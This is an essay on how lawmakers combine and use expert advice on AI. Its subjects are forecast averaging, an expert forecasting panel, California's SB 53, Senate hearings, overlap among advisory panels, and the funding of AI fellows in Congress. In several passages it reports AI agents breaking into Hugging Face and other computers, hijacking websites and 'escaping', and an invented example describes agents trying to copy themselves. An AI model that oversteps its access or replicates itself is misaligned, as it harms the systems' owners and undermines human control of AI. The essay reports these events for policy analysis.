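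Waiting for the outcome does little to show which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance within five years and another gives it 20%. Even the second expert thinks there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen in that time. If none does, a committee that had trusted them equally should put only about 55% on the first being right (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80)).

### Five estimates and three averages

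Suppose five experts, assuming no new law, answer the committee's question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine these estimates.

The **mean** is (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 50) ÷ 5 = 15.6%. It makes sense if one of the five estimates is right and nobody knows which.

The **median** is the middle estimate, 5%. It ignores how extreme the other answers are.

The **geometric mean of odds** first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen, so 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% become 1/99, 1/49, 1/19, 1/4 and 1. Multiplying these gives 1/368,676, and the fifth root of that is about 0.07703. Converting back to a probability gives 0.07703 ÷ 1.07703, or about 7.2%. Lowering one estimate from 1% to 0.1% changes this result a lot but barely changes the arithmetic mean.

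The table shows what happens if one expert becomes more extreme.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 15.6% | 5% | 7.2% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| The lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 3.0% |

The choice of average can decide a vote. Suppose the event would cost $100 billion and a bill would halve its probability. If the bill costs $2 billion, it is worth passing when the probability is above 4%, and all three averages are. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 10% and only the mean is above it, so a committee that receives only one average has in effect left the decision to whoever chose that average.

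Staff could give members something like this instead:

> Five experts put the chance of this event by the end of 2031 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% if Congress passes no new law. The two who gave the highest estimates expect companies to let AI agents run power grids with little supervision. The other three think operators will be more careful. Five people are too few to show what the whole field believes, and two of them work in the same laboratory, so those two may make the same mistakes.

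Members can then ask the grid operators about their plans.

### A panel of AI experts and its record

The experts who gave the Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe estimates belong to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute pays them, partly based on their accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

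About 7% of the people on the institute's recruitment lists (280 of 4,013) had completed a survey. This could bias the results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for a difference nobody measured, such as a general dislike of forecasting.

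The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. It asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030, but first reported their answers as the chances of each scenario. It revised the report after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

The panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The outcomes below for software tasks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the rest come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

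| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous in mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

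Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on employment and GDP by now. Todd, who sits on the panel and made some of the same mistakes, thinks the heads of AI companies predicted the pace best, though they were slightly too optimistic. His scorecard is informal, but it suggests that a witness with a conflict of interest can still be a good forecaster.

People who expected rapid progress made mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but they expected three leading developers to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion.

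This record is a reason to pay more attention to the panel's estimates of harm under rapid progress. It doesn't show that those estimates are too low, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how well people will control it.

### A consensus statement or a map of disagreement

A consensus statement sets out what nearly all experts accept, while a map of disagreement lists the disputed points, the positions people take on each, their reasons, and the evidence that would change their minds. Critics have already complained that the UN panel's consensus plays down disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, both of which a single agreed figure would hide.

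Identifying why experts disagree can also show a committee where to spend its time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A hearing on jobs would therefore learn more about the dispute by asking witnesses how such AI would affect employment than by asking when it will arrive.

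In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that many people produce evidence about AI and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but nobody organises researchers to reach agreement. He wants this to be done by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He suggests three trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to settle disputes, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He wrote the proposal before the UN set up its panel, so the gap he describes is now smaller.

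His model is the IPCC, which defines its terms for likelihood with numbers. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so readers don't have to guess what probability is meant, as they do with "a distinct possibility".

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he has chosen questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law covers. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people who can't agree on a risk may still agree on how to measure it.

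He also concedes that AI companies help to fund NeurIPS and are well represented among its attendees and leaders. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That may work for an author and a reviewer, but it is harder when the whole conference depends on the industry's money. He also accepts that groups seeking consensus tend to play down extreme outcomes, and those are the risks AI experts disagree about most.

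His proposal therefore works much better for choosing safety tests than for estimating the chance of catastrophe. If 90% of specialists think a test is unreliable, a legislature shouldn't write it into law. For catastrophe, the surveys are the most promising part of his plan. NeurIPS could ask a random sample of attendees a few carefully defined questions and publish every answer with the person's field and type of employer, but not their name. Many attendees have never studied catastrophic risk, so the results should separate the answers of those who have from the rest.

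## Judging whether advice had influence

A careful survey of experts may have no effect on what a legislature does, and a law can match an expert's advice by coincidence. Experts and lawmakers are poor judges of whether advice had influence, because experts who seem influential find it easier to raise money and lawmakers like to say that they listened to scientists.

### Three kinds of use

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent decades studying what officials do with research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises the kinds of use she identified, three of which are especially helpful for judging the influence of expert testimony.

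| Kind of use | What happens | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Advice changes a decision | A clause appears, changes or disappears soon after the advice, and the people who drafted it can explain why |
| Conceptual | Advice changes how people understand a problem | Members start asking about something they used to ignore, without a witness prompting them |
| Tactical | People quote advice to support a decision they have already made | The member's position was on record before the advice, and the member quotes only the helpful parts |

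Suppose a senator hears that about 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. She might add a clause to a bill so that it covers attacks by groups of agents. She might stop thinking of rogue AI as a single machine, without changing any bill right away. Or she might quote the number in a speech supporting a liability bill she wrote last year.

An official might use advice in several ways at once, and the National Research Council doubts that officials can sharply separate these uses even in their own case. Quotations are the easiest use to find because they leave a public record, so anyone who only counts citations will probably overrate tactical use and miss slow changes in thinking.

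Weiss interviewed committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989) and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues, but she saw little sign that it changed how they defined a problem. Elsewhere she suggested that research perhaps most often affects policy by gradually changing how people think. Both could be right, since people may not notice their own views shifting over several years.

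Tactical use of evidence has some value. When one side argues from evidence, the other finds that evidence harder to ignore and may look for some of its own.

### What makes legislators use advice

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reached people who manage water, farms and fisheries. They concluded that advice needs to be salient, credible and legitimate at once. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice somebody has to make and arrives in time. It is credible if the audience believes the science is sound, and legitimate if the audience thinks the process was fair and took account of different people's concerns.

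A serious lack of any one of these can make advice fail. For example, the governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for had little interest in the questions it addressed, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries complained that it included too few of their scientists.

Improving one quality can also damage another. If politicians help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant but may look biased. The UN's AI panel doesn't recommend policies, so it looks less partisan but is less useful to a minister choosing between two bills. The EU's panel gave relevant advice when it suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic.

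*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) reached the same conclusion as the earlier paper and, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, drew on more than 30 case studies. The evidence is broad, but its subject is very different from AI. A bigger weakness is that researchers doing a case study usually know whether anyone used the advice, so they may be tempted to call successful advice relevant and the rest irrelevant. The three qualities are therefore more useful as a checklist for planning a consultation than as proof of why one succeeded.

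A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports what they believe was the first such trial of whether outreach changes how Congress uses research. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to a programme or a control group. Staff asked each office in the programme what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. Control offices received publicly available research material.

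About six months later, offices in the programme rated research 7% higher as a way of understanding issues. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or defending existing proposals. All the offices together had introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research evidence. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices had introduced such a bill, but do not make clear whether they mean percentage points. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the shares were about 77% and 54% if they mean percentage points, or about 72% and 58% if they mean a relative difference.

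The survey result is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and was one of three similar comparisons. The result on bills is more convincing because it doesn't rely on what staff said about themselves, and the groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. But a bill counted even if it only called for a new study, and the trial did not test whether any bill passed or whether a researcher's findings shaped it.

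The trial supports asking an office what it needs before sending it an expert, and this should apply to AI too. The size of the effect may be different for AI, though. A large body of research on children is publicly available, whereas developers hold much of the evidence on AI, and their own staff meet members of Congress. But few members know much about AI, so a good meeting could make more difference.

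### Party differences in citing science

Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made an average of 196 more citations in the next two-year Congress than it otherwise would have.

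The parties also cited different papers. Only 5% to 6% of cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, when 12% to 13% would have if party made no difference. This held even when both sides wrote about the same topic. Two think tanks on opposite sides cited 62 papers between them in documents on the minimum wage, with only one paper in common, though one document was mostly about jobs and the other also covered who gains and who loses. Furnas and Wang (2026) looked more closely at the papers both sides cited in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*. These shared papers made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

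Trust may explain part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, such as congressional staff and lobbyists. They found that 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

These figures measure citation, not use. The hearing documents include witnesses' written statements, so a citation may come from a professor whom the chair invited to support a particular view, and it's possible that no committee member read the paper. The study's funders included two progressive organisations, Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, but its data and code are public.

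The data end in 2021, and views on AI don't divide neatly by party. Republican Senator Hawley and Democratic Senator Blumenthal, for example, have worked together on AI for years. But Democrats will chair every congressional committee from January 2027, so documents from AI hearings will probably cite more research. That rise would not prove that experts had become more persuasive.

### From the California report to SB 53

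In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Newsom then asked three people for a report on how California should govern AI: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank; and Li Fei-Fei, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so Newsom had some idea of what advice he might get.

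*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had 24 named reviewers with a wide range of views, including both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. Its writers published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final version on 17 June. They set out eight principles but did not argue for or against any bill.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September. The table compares it with the report's main recommendations.

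| The report's recommendation | Is it in SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish information about safety, security and testing | Yes, in safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees |
| Developers should report harmful events | Partly: the duty covers only critical safety incidents |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Mostly no: developers must describe any outside evaluations but don't have to arrange them, and evaluators get no protection |
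| Officials should be able to update the thresholds for which developers and models a law covers | Partly: a state department suggests changes each year, but the legislature has to make them |
| Developers should be more open about where their data comes from and what effects their models have after release | No |

SB 53 also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). None of the report's eight principles mentions such a cluster.

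There is good evidence that the report influenced SB 53. A California Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the Governor of California (2025) said that the law builds on them. The law also refers to the report, in a passage quoted in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). But it cites the report, along with testimony from legislative hearings, as evidence that AI models could pose a catastrophic risk, not as the source of any particular rule.

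Other explanations account for much of the match. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections, incident reporting, published safety plans and CalCompute. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) dates the new bill's introduction to 7 January, ten weeks before the draft report, and gives a caption that mentions only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The report therefore can't be the original source of the whistleblower rules. New York and Illinois legislators were also considering bills to make developers publish safety plans, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves noted. A floor analysis from the California Legislature names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

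Wiener also had a tactical reason to use the report. A governor who has vetoed one bill will find it awkward to veto another that follows his own experts' advice. Using the report this way would still be a form of influence, because it gave Wiener a good idea of what Newsom might sign.

The report's most likely effect was on which parts of SB 1047 came back. Legislators revived the transparency and incident-reporting duties in 2025, but not the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The report had recommended outside evaluation, so something else, probably opposition from developers or fear of another veto, mattered more here than the experts' advice.

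### What three witnesses asked for in July 2023

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to "write real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). The table lists the main requests in the witnesses' opening statements.

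| Request | Who made it | In US federal law by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the supply of chips, the machines that make them, and AI models | Amodei | Partly: limits on chip exports, which began in October 2022 |
| Make new models pass safety tests before release | Amodei | No: review before release is voluntary |
| Fund research on measuring AI, and shared computing for researchers | Amodei | Partly: some money for testing, and a pilot of the shared computing |
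| License developers and allow independent audits | Bengio; Russell also supported licences | No |
| Use liability to encourage safety | Bengio | No new law |
| Spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable | Bengio | No |
| Research defences against rogue AI in secure laboratories under international oversight | Bengio | No |
| Create a national agency and an international coordinating body | Russell | No |
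| Give people a right to know when they are dealing with a machine | Russell | No general right |
| Ban algorithms that can decide to kill people | Russell | No, though a 2024 defence law says AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons |
| Require a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers | Russell | No |
| Recall systems that break the rules | Russell | No |

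Congress adopted none of the requests that would have forced developers to change how they build or release models. The partial successes are weak evidence of influence because the chip controls came before the hearing and plans for the shared computing were already well advanced.

Any judgment about whether advice had influence should state its date, because policies can be reversed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, which partly met Amodei's second request. The answer would therefore have been different in 2024, before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The framework that later replaced it is voluntary, as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, points out.

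Governments can also use an idea in ways the adviser did not intend. Amodei had asked the government to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". In June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's own models, CyberScoop reports.

At the same hearing, Blumenthal explicitly credited witnesses for a bill he had introduced with Hawley. Experts at earlier hearings had said that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect AI companies, and Blumenthal said the bill was "based on that feedback". The bill did follow the testimony, but Hawley had been trying to weaken Section 230 since 2019, so he needed little persuading. Congress did not pass the bill.

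The order of speeches can also mislead. Blumenthal listed licensing and independent testing as possible rules before any of the three witnesses had spoken, but he had already read their written statements and could have got the ideas there. Sam Altman had also recommended licensing in May, so we can't tell from the July hearing alone where Blumenthal got that idea.

Russell's request for a kill switch was the most far-sighted. He wanted it to operate if an AI system broke into other computers, and three years later OpenAI's agents did so. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representative Ted Lieu called for a kill switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office. Lieu may have remembered Russell's testimony, but the incident is enough to explain his proposal, so the accuracy of Russell's warning does not show that it had influence.

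### Hawley's letter to OpenAI

Senator Hawley clearly used experts' statements in his letter to Altman of 9 September 2026. Axios quotes him as writing that "three Anthropic researchers" had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, identifies two of the sources as social media posts by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended. Hawley asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, with answers due by 1 October.

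It is harder to show that the warnings caused the investigation. Hawley attributed it to new evidence about the incident and accused OpenAI of removing important details from its report. In August, a letter from Representative Casar's office had already called for a full investigation and federal guardrails. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published another letter to Altman, dated 9 September, that opened with OpenAI's agents hijacking public websites. Hawley had also demanded documents from technology companies about their chatbots a year earlier (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He would probably have written to OpenAI that autumn even if Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing.

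The warnings may have widened the investigation. Hawley said it would cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" as well as the hacking. But he ended up asking Altman who is liable when AI goes rogue, and liability has long interested him. At the July 2023 hearing, he called the right to sue AI companies "absolutely critical".

Hawley announced his liability bill about three weeks after the letter. By early December the bill had not become law, so the warnings' effect on legislation is still unknown. If the final text deals only with damage from hacking, the warnings probably served mainly to make the case for it sound urgent. Rules on keeping advanced AI under human control would be better evidence that the warnings had changed how Hawley saw the problem.

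### How to test a claim of influence

In this invented example, the adviser Hanna Brandt gives a committee her prepared answer about AI escapes in March. She proposes the 72-hour reporting rule and counts an escape only if the copied agent runs for at least a day. In September the committee approves a bill with that rule and definition, and her university announces that her testimony "led to" the bill. A researcher could test the university's claim in five steps.

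1. **Check the timing.** Find the earliest draft, speech or letter that contains the idea, and the date when the advice first reached the staff. That date may be well before the hearing, because staff read written statements and talk to witnesses privately. Here, a draft from January already has the 72-hour rule but doesn't define an escape.
2. **Match the text.** Look for details that other people would be unlikely to choose. If half of all similar bills have a 72-hour deadline anyway, finding one here only doubles the odds that it came from Brandt. If only one bill in 50 would otherwise require the copy to run for a day, that match multiplies the odds by 50. A copied mistake is even better evidence. It also helps to look for deletions, since good advice may have kept a bad clause out of the bill.
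3. **Ask the participants.** Ask the person who drafted the clause where it came from before mentioning Brandt, and ask someone who opposed it too. The drafter says that she took the definition from a footnote in Brandt's statement. The senator's press officer says only that the office "listened to many experts", which is too vague to help.
4. **Look for rival explanations.** List everyone else who wanted the same thing, as well as any incident or election that made it more popular. In this case a trade association had proposed a similar definition in April, but without the one-day condition.
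5. **Estimate what would have happened without the advice.** The best comparison is a similar group of legislators who didn't receive it. Another committee wrote a bill on the same subject that spring without hearing from Brandt. It has a 72-hour rule but leaves "escape" undefined.

Congress would probably have considered the reporting rule without Brandt, but with a vaguer definition of what companies had to report. Her university should therefore credit her with the definition and drop the claim about the rule.

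## Relying on a few well-known experts

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. He also reviewed a draft of the California report that influenced SB 53. A government that took advice from all four would partly be hearing from Bengio each time. He knows the subject well, so this may do no harm, but a government that doesn't notice the overlap could treat the four as independent sources.

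### Why the same names keep coming up

Committee staff may have only a week or two to fill a panel. They can't read a new field's research in that time, so they ask colleagues, check who testified last time and search the news, all of which favour people who are already known. Little research examines how staff choose AI experts, but the drop in researchers at the committees that had relied on the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that staff can't easily spare the time to find new experts.

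A small early advantage can grow. Suppose two experts are equally good and staff toss a coin to choose the first witness. After that, each expert's chance of being invited is proportional to one plus the number of times they have already testified. The expert chosen first has a two in three chance of getting the second invitation and, in the long run, a 75% chance of getting more than half of all invitations. A 2018 study of Dutch grants for young researchers, by Thijs Bol and colleagues, found a similar effect in science funding. Applicants who only just won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who only just missed one, although reviewers had given them nearly the same scores.

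Staff also remember people they have met. In August 2026 Stanford University held a three-day course on AI for congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the California report, as one of the conveners. Such courses are probably useful, and there is no evidence that this one led to any invitations. But a staffer who needs a witness the following month may well start with the course's speakers.

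Prizes are another shortcut for judging expertise. *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (RTL Today, 2026) introduces Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, "computing's Nobel". He told AFP that the world needs guardrails for AI like those for nuclear weapons. He won the award for work on neural networks, so it is excellent evidence that he understands how AI models learn, but not that he understands arms control. His recent research on AI safety is a better reason to ask him about losing control of AI. Instead of relying on prizes, staff can ask what a person has done on the committee's question in the past two years.

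### Seventeen people on two or more lists

The table compares five lists of people who advise governments on AI. The hearings are the ones on 4 June, 30 September and 10 December 2026, all before Congress's homeland security committees.

| List | People | Also on another list |
|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 | 10 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 4 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | About 160 | 17 |
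| Reviewers of the California report | 24 | 7 |
| Witnesses at three hearings | 13 | 1 |

The names come from the European Commission, the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Bengio and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues, and the committees' witness lists. For the International AI Safety Report, the count includes the writers, advisers, individual reviewers and the government nominees on a July 2025 UK government list, but not the secretariat.

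Two entries count as the same person if the full names agree, allowing for accents, word order and obvious misspellings, and if the person's job, field or nationality also fits. Markus Anderljung counts as a match even though the California report misspells his surname. Cassidy Nelson of the EU panel does not match Alondra Nelson, an adviser to the international report, because their first names differ.

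Seventeen people are on at least two lists, and all of them worked on the International AI Safety Report.

| Lists | People |
|---|---|
| International report, EU, UN and California | Yoshua Bengio |
| International report, EU and California | Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage |
| International report, EU and a hearing | Marius Hobbhahn |
| International report and EU | Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave, Fredrik Heintz, José Hernández-Orallo, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Charlotte Stix |
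| International report and UN | Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf |
| International report and California | David Evan Harris, Arvind Narayanan, Jessica Newman, Helen Toner |

The 17 people who appear on more than one list make up about 6% of the roughly 280 people on the five lists. Eight of the 17 were only informal reviewers of the international report, which may have meant sending no more than a page of comments. Leaving out the report's informal reviewers lowers the count to 12, still about 6% of those remaining. Three of the eight, Anderljung, Brundage and Hobbhahn, still count because they appear on two other lists. Counting the California report's writers as well as its reviewers would raise the total from 17 to 21. Adding Senator Sanders's two events instead would raise it to 19. The two additions would be Zeng Yi, who spoke at the April panel and was China's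 nominee to advise on the international report, and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to that report whom The Next Web named as a speaker for the September briefing.

Whether this overlap is large depends on how many people could have served. The ten matches between the EU panel and the international report are about what we would expect if each had drawn names at random from the same pool of about 1,000 people (60 × 160 ÷ 1,000 is 9.6). The seven matches with the California reviewers fit a pool of about 550. More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's panel, though not all of them would have been qualified. The overlap is therefore noticeable, but these bodies are far from all drawing on the same small group of people.

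Overlap alone does not show bias. Bengio and Narayanan are both on the list but disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become. Counting individual experts can also miss concentration among organizations. The industrial security firm Dragos sent one executive to the September hearing and is due to send another in December, and AI Now will also have supplied two witnesses in 2026.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

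The usual reason for asking several experts is that their mistakes partly cancel out. This works less well if they tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent judgements a group of partly similar experts is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all the experts make the same error.

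The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average typically is from the truth. If each expert's error has variance V and the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has variance V/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance rises to V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing V by this variance gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate.

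| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from ten to forty adds the equivalent of less than half an independent opinion, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 3.3. Choosing people who make different mistakes helps much more. Two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, are worth 4.5 independent opinions, while ten people from one group are worth 2.7.

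The same arithmetic applies to whole reports. If three panels reach the same conclusion and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a minister has the equivalent of 1.5 independent reports.

The formula assumes that everyone gives a number, that staff take a simple average, that the experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also assumes that the group doesn't tend to answer too high or too low, which is doubtful for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's large panel mostly underestimated AI progress, and adding more people with the same tendency would not have helped.

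Nobody knows ρ for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. The values of 0.1 and 0.3 are illustrations. The formula also does not account for facts or arguments. One investigator who has read the logs is a better source on what OpenAI's agents did in July than forty professors who have not.

### Shared errors, money and blind spots

Suppose an adviser named Hanna Brandt serves on three panels, and each panel's report cites her laboratory's finding that four of 50 AI agents tried to copy themselves. Brandt later discovers that three of the four were false alarms. All three reports now need correcting, and a minister who thought three panels had confirmed the finding learns that they all relied on the same experiment.

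Damage to an expert's reputation spreads in the same way. If a newspaper revealed that Brandt had taken an undeclared payment from a developer, opponents could use it against all three reports, including chapters she never saw. Even open advocacy carries some of this risk. Bengio has kept the UN panel away from policy recommendations, but he makes them himself in interviews. The international report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views, but a politician who dislikes Bengio's views on arms control may dismiss the report before reading the disclaimer.

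Experts who share a funder may also share assumptions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung works, and the Georgetown research centre where Toner works. That doesn't mean the money changed their minds. A foundation that worries about catastrophe can shape a field by hiring and training people who already share the worry, all of whom may be sincere. Experts who trained in the same few laboratories can also pick up the same habits, such as trusting the same tests.

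Advisory bodies that draw on the same people can leave out the same subjects. The international report dropped environmental effects in 2026, and Bommasani and colleagues left the environmental effects of data centres and AI's effects on work out of their California report. A legislator who relied on those two reports would learn little about how much water and electricity data centres use. The shared reviewers probably didn't cause this gap, since the California writers were following what they understood the governor to have requested. But people who specialise in the most advanced models are less likely to notice a missing chapter on power grids.

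An expert panel can end up without dissenters even if no one decides to exclude them. If staff ask each member to recommend another expert, most will name someone they respect, and people often respect colleagues who share their assumptions.

### The dispute over AI fellows in Congress

In October 2023 a long argument began over who was paying for AI expertise inside the US government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that some were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Most of the foundation's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

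Bordelon described the fellows as part of a network that wanted Washington to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of its agenda. That could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune's AI newsletter, went further and called the influence covert.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the idea of licensing AI developers, which she said the foundation was promoting. She argued that only some companies could cope with such a system, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Raji later helped write the California report, so at least one group that included several of the recurring experts also included a critic.

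Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship. Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to the foundation, he said, until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. (The New American, a conservative magazine, reproduced both Raji's remarks and Levine's from Politico's article.)

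The fellows are mostly absent from the published coverage, so the case for their work has come mainly from Horizon. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon's founders wanted to close the gap between policymakers and new technology, because lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Horizon trained people with technical skills, most of whom had a background in AI or biotechnology, and helped them find placements of one or two years.

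Levine's reply addresses direct control but not selection. A foundation that provides a new organisation's first funding has already chosen whose judgement to back, and doesn't need to interview the fellows. However, fellows answer to the office where they work, and a senator can ignore their advice. Their presence in a negotiation doesn't show that they changed a law. Congress has not created a licensing system since then, so if that was the aim, it has failed so far.

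In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in the resulting laws than Open Philanthropy did.

Critics targeted Horizon again in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put Open Philanthropy's initial funding at $2.9 million and stressed Horizon's links to effective altruism. It also noted that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to support export controls on advanced chips. Those controls cost American chip makers sales in China, so the network was not simply promoting the technology industry's interests.

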